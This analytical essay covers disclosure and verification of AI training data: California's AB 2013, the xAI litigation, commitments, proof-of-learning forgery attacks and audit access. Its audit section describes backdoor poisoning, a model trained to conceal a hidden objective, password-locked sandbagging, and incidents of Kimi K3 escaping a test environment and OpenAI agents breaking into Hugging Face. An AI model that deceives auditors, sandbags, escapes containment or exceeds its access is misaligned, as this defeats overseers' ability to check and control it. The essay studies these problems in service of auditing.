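*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the 12 topics that AB 2013 requires developers to cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data, the approximate number of data points, and how the data serves the system's purpose. They must state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether these include personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights. They must also cover cleaning and processing, synthetic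 data, and when they collected and first used the data. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open models.

A developer can answer "yes" to California's question about intellectual property without helping a particular author, because nearly any large collection of web pages includes copyrighted text. The EU form is more useful to the 500-article publisher because it requires developers to name crawlers and at least some websites, neither of which is among California's 12 topics.

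The disclosures companies have published so far are very general. OpenAI's disclosure sorts the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of the company's data collection to around 2018, but the summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period that began in 2013, with no explanation of the difference. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups of sources.

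Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that OpenAI's statement does not tell copyright holders whether the company used their work, and compares such disclosures to theatre. Orr also doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable, because a list does not explain why a developer chose the contents or how its crawler selects pages. That criticism is fair if the aim is to judge how a company makes decisions, but a publisher trying to prove that a developer used its articles needs a list of contents and does not have one.

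AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

xAI has sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the requirements are too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect. This conflicts with Open Future's view that developers all use roughly the same data. Both could be partly right, since a company may have little to hide about the public web pages it used but a good deal to hide about the private datasets it bought or the proportions in which it mixed them.

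California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. This answer has some support, because xAI has published both a California disclosure and an EU summary for Grok 4.5 in which it confirms using all six main types of source. xAI's stronger argument is that the law does not make clear how much more detail the state could demand.

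On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strictly than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state urged the court to uphold Bernal's decision because transparency serves "an important governmental interest".

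At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so xAI could lose it and still argue that the law is unconstitutional.

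## Whether a developer can certify its training data

OpenAI discloses training data when it writes that it trained a model on Common Crawl. To certify that statement, the company would need evidence beyond its own word, such as a report from an inspector who has seen the files. A proof goes further, because anyone can check it without trusting the developer or an inspector.

A developer can claim that it used a particular dataset, or that it used nothing else. The publisher needs to establish the second claim to know that the developer left out its 500 articles. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. An outsider who has the disclosed data can test whether the model assigns it a higher probability than comparable text, which is evidence that the developer used it. Finding data that the developer failed to disclose is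 much harder, because the outsider has to know which texts to look for. The publisher does know, but it would still have to rely on the detection tests, with their error rates.

### Committing to a dataset

Most technical schemes start with hashes, the strings that software computes from files. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash of its data now and reveal the data later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about the data and must prevent the developer from later passing off different data as the original.

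With a single hash for the whole dataset, the developer would have to reveal all the data to prove that one document is in it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. To show that a document is in the dataset, the developer reveals the hashes that connect it to the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that this takes about log₂ n hashes for n documents. For the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's final mix, that would be 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

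A tree can also show that a document is missing, if the developer sorts the hashes before building it. The developer reveals the two entries on either side of the place where the missing document's hash would go. If those entries are next to each other, the document isn't in the tree. (Someone must first confirm that the developer sorted the whole tree.)

But a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. To certify anything about the model, the developer also has to show that the weights came from training on the committed dataset.

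### Replaying the training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a detailed log to connect a model to its training data. The log's main purpose is to let developers show that they trained a model themselves and did not steal it. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records the data used between them, along with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A checker then picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint on the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

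When a checker repeats part of a logged training run, the result seldom matches the log exactly. Computers round off when they add, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would still take at least as much work as training the model.

Faking a proof-of-learning turned out to take much less computation than producing a real one. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described an attack in which a forger makes up the checkpoints, then alters the data until it appears to lead from each one to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack worked only under some settings, but they devised two simpler attacks. Their team included everyone who had designed proof-of-learning.

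In one attack, a forger draws a straight line from some starting weights to the finished ones, logs points along it as checkpoints, and claims to have used a tiny learning rate. When the checker replays a step, the weights hardly move, and the gap to the next logged checkpoint is small enough to pass for rounding error. The forged log passed even when the checker replayed every step. The log could list any data, so passing this check may be no evidence of what the developer trained on.

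The other attack exploits a shortcut that Jia and colleagues had suggested to save work, which was to check only the largest updates in each pass through the data. The forger knew that the checker would replay five updates per pass, so he made five large, genuine ones and invented the rest. Both attacks were on image classifiers, which are far smaller than commercial language models. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training works, and suggested commitments as a promising direction.

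### Leaving a document out of the record

Forgery is easier for a developer accused of using a particular work, because it already has a genuine log and only needs to remove one item.

The idea comes from research on making trained models "unlearn" data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) used training logs to argue that unlearning is not always well defined, since different data can produce nearly the same weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turned this into a "proof of repudiation", a way to deny a positive membership test.

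A model is trained on small batches of examples, and each batch shifts the model's weights in some direction. Kong and colleagues' software replaces every batch in the log that contains the disputed image. It chooses each replacement from 200 batches without the image, picking the one that shifts the weights most similarly. The new log describes a training run that never used the image but seems to produce almost the same model.

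They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They counted a record as valid if membership tests gave the same answers for the real model and the model produced by the forged log. They report valid records for at least 98.8 percent of the MNIST images and 87.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 images.

Kong and colleagues think a forged training log would raise enough doubt to defeat a claim in court that a work was in the training data. That seems too strong for a civil case, where the question is what probably happened, and the forged log shows only that the developer *could* have trained without the work. The finding does more to weaken a developer's own log as evidence of innocence, since a dishonest developer could forge one.

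The researchers tested the method by removing images from classifiers with between 61,700 and 5.75 million parameters. They did not try to remove a publisher's archive from a language model. The forgery fails for unusual examples, because no other batch changes the weights in exactly the same way. It also fails if the checker knows how many items were in the original dataset, because the forged one is smaller.

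A stricter checker would catch many of these forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the errors left by forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences in weights that appear when someone honestly repeats a training step. A checker with the original hardware and software might be able to require an exact match, which the existing forgeries can't produce.

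*The Measure of Deception* (2025) also suggests that forging is hard, because only a small share of possible data points would produce nearly the same update as the original. But it analyzes only a single replaced step and leaves open whether a forger could make an error in one step and correct it in a later one.

### Committing before training

All of these forgeries start from a finished model, so the forger can choose data to fit the final weights. In a repudiation, the forger also knows which disputed work to leave out. If the developer had committed to its data before training, it would have had to leave the work out of the commitment before anyone complained about it. The commitment can also fix the size of the dataset, which is enough to expose Kong and colleagues' forgery.

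Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, built a method around this idea, called proof-of-training-data. The random seed fixes a model's starting weights as well as the order of its training data. In their method, the developer has to compute the seed from the dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. If the developer later replaced a document, the new seed would not match the checkpoints.

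The developer gives its data, code and checkpoints to a checker, who must keep them secret. The checker first runs some tests that need little computing. A text's trace in a model is strongest just after training on it, so the text logged for each interval should stand out at the checkpoint that follows. When run on 1 percent of the data, the new tests use 1.3 percent as much computing as the training run, not counting any intervals that the checker then replays. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

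These tests show that the developer used the data it logged. They can't reveal extra data, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Extra data may still show up as an unusually large change in the weights, or when the checker replays the interval. In the GPT-2 experiment, the smallest addition was 5 percent of one interval, or about 25 million tokens. That is roughly 50 times the size of the publisher's archive, assuming 1,000 tokens per article. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions and "cannot yet detect copyright violations". The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at problems, because nobody can commit to that data in advance.

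*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a log that a separate program writes while the model is training. For each update, the program records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. It also replays a random sample of updates, about 1 percent in the main experiments. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters this way on two graphics processors took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

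That overhead is small enough for practical use, but the method has drawbacks for the publisher. The recording program runs on the developer's own machines, and the practical version assumes that the developer can't copy or alter the program's scrambled code. Liu and Sharma also say that the training data must be open for the method to catch a developer that falsely claims to have withheld a text from training, and the publisher could search open data without the method.

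Random replays have a further problem with small archives. If a checker replays each update with probability q, and the developer secretly used other data in k updates, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If the checker replays 1 percent of the updates, it has a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that cheated in about 300 of them. But large training runs often use several million tokens per update, and the 500 articles contain about half a million tokens. A dishonest developer could put the whole archive into one update and have a 99 percent chance of going undetected. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the checker would have to replay 95 percent of the training run.

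A pirated library is much harder to hide than one small publisher's articles. Books3 contains about 20 billion tokens, enough to fill 5,000 updates of 4 million tokens each, so a checker who replays random updates would almost certainly find at least one of them. Random replays can therefore support a developer's claim that it didn't use a pirated library, but not its claim that it didn't use the small publisher's articles.

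### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a given training program, starting from random weights and using only the committed data, produced the committed model. The proof could cover every update without anyone repeating the training, and it would establish that the developer used the dataset and nothing else.

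The difficulty is how long the proofs take to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an existing system, takes 882 seconds to prove a single update to an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 updates in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, without allowing for GPT-2 having 12 times as many parameters. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for a different network of about 10 million parameters, but the larger of the Olmo 3 models has about 3,200 times as many.

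Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow to be practical. They also cite a more optimistic paper from June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by having the developer prove a different claim. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, they estimate that producing the proof takes 131 seconds, based on adding up timings for the separate parts of the calculation. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

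The proof doesn't show what data the developer used, but it could help the publisher. Dataset inference needs probabilities that many commercial services withhold. A developer could use this method to supply trustworthy scores without handing over its weights. Scoring the first 512 tokens of the 500 articles and 40 unpublished ones would take at least 20 hours. The publisher would still have to defend its choice of comparison texts.

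*ZKPROV* (2025) also avoids proving every training step. It links a model to datasets that an authority has signed, so that someone in a regulated field such as healthcare can check that the developer trained on approved data. This check does not show what data the developer left out.

| Method | Largest model in the experiments | Reported cost | How much of the training it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
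| Choi and colleagues' transcript | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus replays | Cheap tests on every interval, replays of a few |
| Liu and Sharma's signed log | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Logs every update, replays about 1% |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per update | Every update it proves |
| *zkDL* | 10 million | Under 1 second per update | Every update it proves |
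| Liang and colleagues' proof of loss | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | None |

Secure hardware could also cover every update, with far less extra computation. Some recent processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a program in a protected area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The processor then signs a statement of which program ran, using a key built in by the manufacturer. A training program could hash each document as it read it, and the processor could sign the root of the resulting hash tree along with a hash of the finished weights.

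The publisher would then have to trust the manufacturer and whoever reviewed the training program. It would also have to trust that nobody had broken into the processors. Developers often keep the processors in their own buildings, which makes breaking in easier for them. A large run can involve thousands of processors, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

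### Inspectors, certificates and open data

An inspector who can read the training data can search it for rewritten copies, which hashes would miss. The studios' experts have this access in the Midjourney case. Choi and colleagues suggest running checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so that the data never leaves. But the inspector still needs some reason to believe that the model was trained on these files and no others, which in the Midjourney case is a sworn declaration.

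The inspector could instead repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method for a trusted auditor to do this while controlling the rounding differences between machines. In one comparison, the training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. For a commercial language model, an audit that costs as much as the original training would be hard to justify in a dispute about 500 articles.

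Private certification is much cheaper. Fairly Trained, a non-profit launched in 2024 by the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models trained only on material that the developer owns or has licensed, or that is in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. Applicants describe their data, how they check who holds the rights, and what records they keep. Applying gives a company a reason to put its records in order, but the certificate depends on the applicant's honesty. It also certifies that the developer had permission to use its data, without identifying the works included, so a certified developer might have used the publisher's articles under a licence from a company that resells news archives.

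A developer can also release all of its training data, as the makers of Olmo and Apertus do, so that the publisher can search it. But a search can't show whether the developer used any data it didn't release. Outsiders can partly check this for Olmo by replaying the training, as Banaei and colleagues did for one stage.

Pleias, a French company, has published the synthetic dataset on which it trained its small Baguettotron model. Searching that dataset would show whether it contains a given publisher's articles, but not whether the models that helped write the dataset were trained on them. Many commercial developers couldn't publish all their training data, because it includes archives licensed on confidential terms and customers' conversations.

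### Showing that 500 articles were absent

Suppose a developer expects disputes and wants to be able to show that it didn't use the publisher's articles. It would have to do the following:

1. Before training, hash every document, sort the hashes, build a tree and deposit the root with a neutral party. The developer also records where each document came from, and repeats all this whenever it adds data, including in post-training.
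2. Compute the seed from the committed data. If training starts from an existing model, the developer needs the same records for that model.
3. During training, log the data in each update along with a fingerprint of the weights, and save checkpoints.
4. Afterwards, commit to the final weights and let a checker confirm that these are the weights customers use.
5. When the publisher complains, reveal the neighbouring hashes for each of the 500 articles, about a megabyte in all.
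6. Let an inspector replay updates, or supply signed hardware reports that cover every update.

If every check passes, the publisher knows only that the developer's data contained no exact copy of any of the 500 files. The developer would have extracted the text from web pages with its own software, so its copies would probably differ from the publisher's by a caption, a menu or a few spaces. Any such difference changes the hash, so a developer that had used all 500 articles could pass the test without cheating.

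A better record would cover short passages. Software could remove punctuation, make every letter lowercase, and then hash every run of 40 words. A copy of an article with a different headline would still match in hundreds of places. If one passage started at each token, the hashes for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take up about 190 terabytes, which a large developer could store. A match might mean only that another website had quoted the article, but the developer's record of sources would show whether it had.

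A search for shared runs of 40 words would still miss paraphrases and other synthetic text that have no such run in common with the original. The developer would therefore have to keep the source text and prompt for every synthetic document, and the inspector would have to search by meaning as well as wording. Searching by meaning can't always show whether a text was derived from a particular article, because a rival newspaper's report of the same event may be as close in meaning as a paraphrase.

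Text generated by another company's model is even harder to certify, because the developer may not know what that model was trained on. The developer could certify at most that its data contained no 40-word passage from the articles and that it never gave a model any of the articles to rewrite. A developer that didn't commit to its data before training can't do so afterward, and would have to rely on an inspector and a sworn statement.

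## What a safety audit needs to know about training data

The publisher with 500 articles knows what to look for and can give an inspector the exact text, but a safety auditor often can't. The auditor may suspect only that something in the training has made a model dangerous, or may need to confirm that the developer left out a whole subject.

Auditors ultimately care about a model's behaviour, which they can test directly. They need to know about the training data when that behaviour could mislead them. This can happen if the developer trained the model on the test questions, a filter missed dangerous material, or someone planted harmful documents. It can also happen if training gave the model an aim that it conceals, or if the model picked up traits from another model's output.

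### Test questions in the training data

Training on test questions can mislead an auditor. The model may look more dangerous than it is if the questions come from a test of hacking ability, or safer than it is, which is the worse mistake, if they come from a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

Outside detection works better for test questions than for most other text, as Shi and colleagues' results on school maths problems and the ordering test for benchmarks showed. But reworded questions are harder to detect, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on them can also raise a model's score.

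A public summary does little to help an auditor check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, because the EU form doesn't require developers to name a dataset as small as a few thousand questions. With access to the training data, an auditor could search it for each question by wording and by meaning, then score the model only on questions with no match.

An auditor can also avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret. This requires no records from the developer, but experts have to write the questions, and the scores aren't comparable with published ones.

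Training records also can't explain every suspicious score. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped a test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online. An auditor needs the test logs to catch that.

### Removing dangerous material

In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish its weights. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement learning tasks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

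The previous model, K3, scored only 33.3 percent, according to Constantin. So even if an auditor confirmed all of Moonshot's statement, the new model would still be good at hacking. The scores don't show whether this is because the filter missed some material or because general programming skill is enough for most of the tasks.

Anyone with the weights can measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks. They would also need the version trained on unfiltered data to repeat Moonshot's comparison, and the data itself to see what the company removed.

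A model's abilities are an unreliable guide to its training data, as the debate over Moonshot's K3 shows. British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated corporate network. It got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards institute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have done worse because Moonshot trained it mostly on the output of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so that output would contain few examples of hacking. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output. But a model whose developer had filtered out hacking material, or never collected much of it, could get the same low score.

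The best evidence on what filtering can do comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on "dual-use" biology, meaning research that could help people make weapons as well as medicines. Their filter has two stages:

1. Software checks each document for at least two terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers and similar documents. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents pass.
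2. A small classifier examines the remaining documents and removes those it judges dangerous.

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list flagged. The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology and no worse on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

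This difference suggests a test for auditors who can fine-tune a model. If dangerous knowledge comes back after a few dozen steps, it was probably already in the weights, even if the developer says it was filtered out of the training data. A slow recovery would support the developer's claim. The auditor would need similar models with known training data to judge what counts as slow.

Filtering training data doesn't make the finished product safe, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

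In the EU's public summary, a developer describes how it removed illegal content. A published virology paper is legal, so the developer can complete the summary without mentioning a biology filter.

An auditor with access to the final training data could run a classifier on it. To estimate how much the classifier had missed, experts could read a random sample of the documents it passed. If they read n documents and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95 percent confident that:

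share of dangerous documents < 3 / n (approximately)

If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds none that are dangerous, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the collection is dangerous. A collection the size of Olmo 3's, with 3.15 billion web pages, could still contain about 3 million dangerous pages. Sampling can show that a filter worked well overall, but not that a particular recipe is missing.

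### Poisoned documents

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, which is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each of their poisoned documents started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

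The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work but 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. An attacker would need half as many documents as there are articles in the small publisher's archive.

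In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

An attack on a commercial model would be harder in some ways. The poisoned pages would have to get past the developer's filters, and quality filters remove text like random gibberish. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened one of the backdoors. The largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger than those in the study, so the figure of 250 may not hold for them.

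Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because nobody types the trigger, and an outside tester would have to guess it. A public summary of the training data wouldn't help, since even a complete list of websites doesn't show which pages an attacker has altered.

An auditor who read a million of Olmo 3's web pages at random would have only about an 8 percent chance of finding even one of 250 poisoned pages. Using software to search for unusual strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents would be better. That would probably catch the poison in this experiment, but a careful attacker could vary the wording.

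Cryptographic records of training don't solve this problem, because poisoned pages from the web would be in the log along with everything else.

### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports the experiment that bears most directly on whether auditors need training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model an objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and had four teams investigate.

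The objective involved reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well. Marks and colleagues prepared the model in three stages:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. All of the biases were fictional. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later study, lists some of them, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate.
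2. They trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It then also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

The four teams knew neither the objective nor how Marks and colleagues had trained the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model through an API and failed to find it.

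The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They also wrote prompts designed to bring out strange behaviour and analysed the training data.

The data was valuable because it included the documents that described the biases. A team that noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search the data and find an explanation in plain English. But the three winning teams also had the weights, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the data contributed on its own. The data was also unusually easy to search for clues. A real developer's files are unlikely to contain documents that spell out a hidden aim, especially if the aim arose by accident during reinforcement learning. In that case, the most useful records might be the code that awarded the rewards and the model's highest-scoring attempts.

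Later researchers have recovered some of the same information without searching the data. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that models assign to each possible next token, and it found words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which point to particular biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second, honest persona that reviews a model's answers. In a version built on Meta's Llama 3.3, this persona named the specific bias that the model was exploiting. An auditor would need more access to the model than a chat window provides to use either method.

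Other work suggests that hidden behaviours are often harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary chat. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58.0 percent. It used another model to write many openings, which the suspected model then continued as plain text. Tools for examining the model's internal activity did less well.

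In *AuditBench*, the success rate varied widely with how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The average across all tools was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The model in the Anthropic experiment had also learned from documents, so that experiment's results may be too optimistic. None of the agent's tools searched the training data, so *AuditBench* doesn't show how much searching it would have helped.

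An audit can fail even with access to the weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt included a password. The auditors could examine the models' internal activity but didn't know how the other team had trained them. After 160 hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right.

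Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors could remove the deception more reliably than they could detect it. The training data would probably have shown which models were sandbagging, because it contained the deliberately weak answers. A developer that had trained a model to sandbag on purpose would have strong reason to withhold those files, so an auditor would also need some assurance that the records were complete.

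### Traits inherited from another model

In some cases an auditor could read every training document and still miss the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

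The same process that passes on a harmless fondness for cats can also pass on misaligned behaviour, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). A developer could carefully filter a teacher's output and still transmit a trait it didn't know the teacher had.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is fragile. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. It also usually disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

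In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model. They also found that traits could pass between models with different starting weights, training data or designs, though usually much more weakly. Among runs in which the student named the target animal with a higher probability than any comparison model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model. It was 0.8 points when the two differed in both starting weights and data order. The risk therefore seems greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related model, which is common.

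Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to turn an input into four numbers. A student model was then trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists, with all digits filtered out. The student learned part of the calculation and gave its answers in the right format every time. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, not on the text alone.

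*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard inspection or filtering of a dataset doesn't reveal inherited traits. So the auditor needs to know where the data came from, including which model generated it and which earlier model that one was built on. The EU's public summary is more useful here than for the other questions because it names at least some of the models that generated synthetic data.

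Knowing the teacher doesn't reveal the trait. Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for one without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. Skills should vary from dataset to dataset, whereas a trait that the teacher adds to everything should change the weights in much the same way every time. They estimate its direction as:

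trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change in the weights

S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, so multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of whatever varies most. The auditor then exaggerates the change in the resulting direction and reads what the model writes. In the experiments, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers on unrelated subjects. The calculation produces a direction even when there is no trait, so the auditor has to interpret the result. It also requires the base model and several datasets from the teacher, which outsiders rarely have.

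### What regulators and auditors can obtain

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The training data information required by Annex XI includes the data's type and origin, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing. Open models are exempt unless they are in this group.

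This documentation could answer some questions that the public summary doesn't, such as whether a developer used a filter for dangerous biology and how it worked. But the developer writes the documentation itself, and regulators must keep it confidential.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can do this if the documentation is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. In extreme cases it can order a developer to withdraw a model.

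The Act's article on evaluations doesn't mention training data. The Office might be able to demand the data under its separate power to request information, if it could show it needed the data to check compliance. A lack of staff may limit the Office more than the law does. In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cited a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

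The EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits developers of the most powerful models to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluators, from sending prompts with minimal background information to examining the model's internals with comprehensive information about it. Evaluators often get only the first of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to training data as "currently highly limited".

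Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published commitment is only to hire an auditor and does not mention training data.

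A recent investigation shows how narrow such access can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

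### Secrecy, security and size

Developers have serious reasons to keep auditors away from their data. It can contain trade secrets and confidential material, and an auditor's copy could leak. A leaked list of the documents that a biology filter removed would help someone trying to make a weapon find useful information.

Most of these risks come from giving the auditor a copy of the data, which isn't always necessary. The auditor can work on the developer's premises or send in a program that searches the data and returns only the results. A private version of the public index that Nik Khah used could report how often a phrase appears without showing the documents. The auditor would still need evidence that the index covered everything the developer had used.

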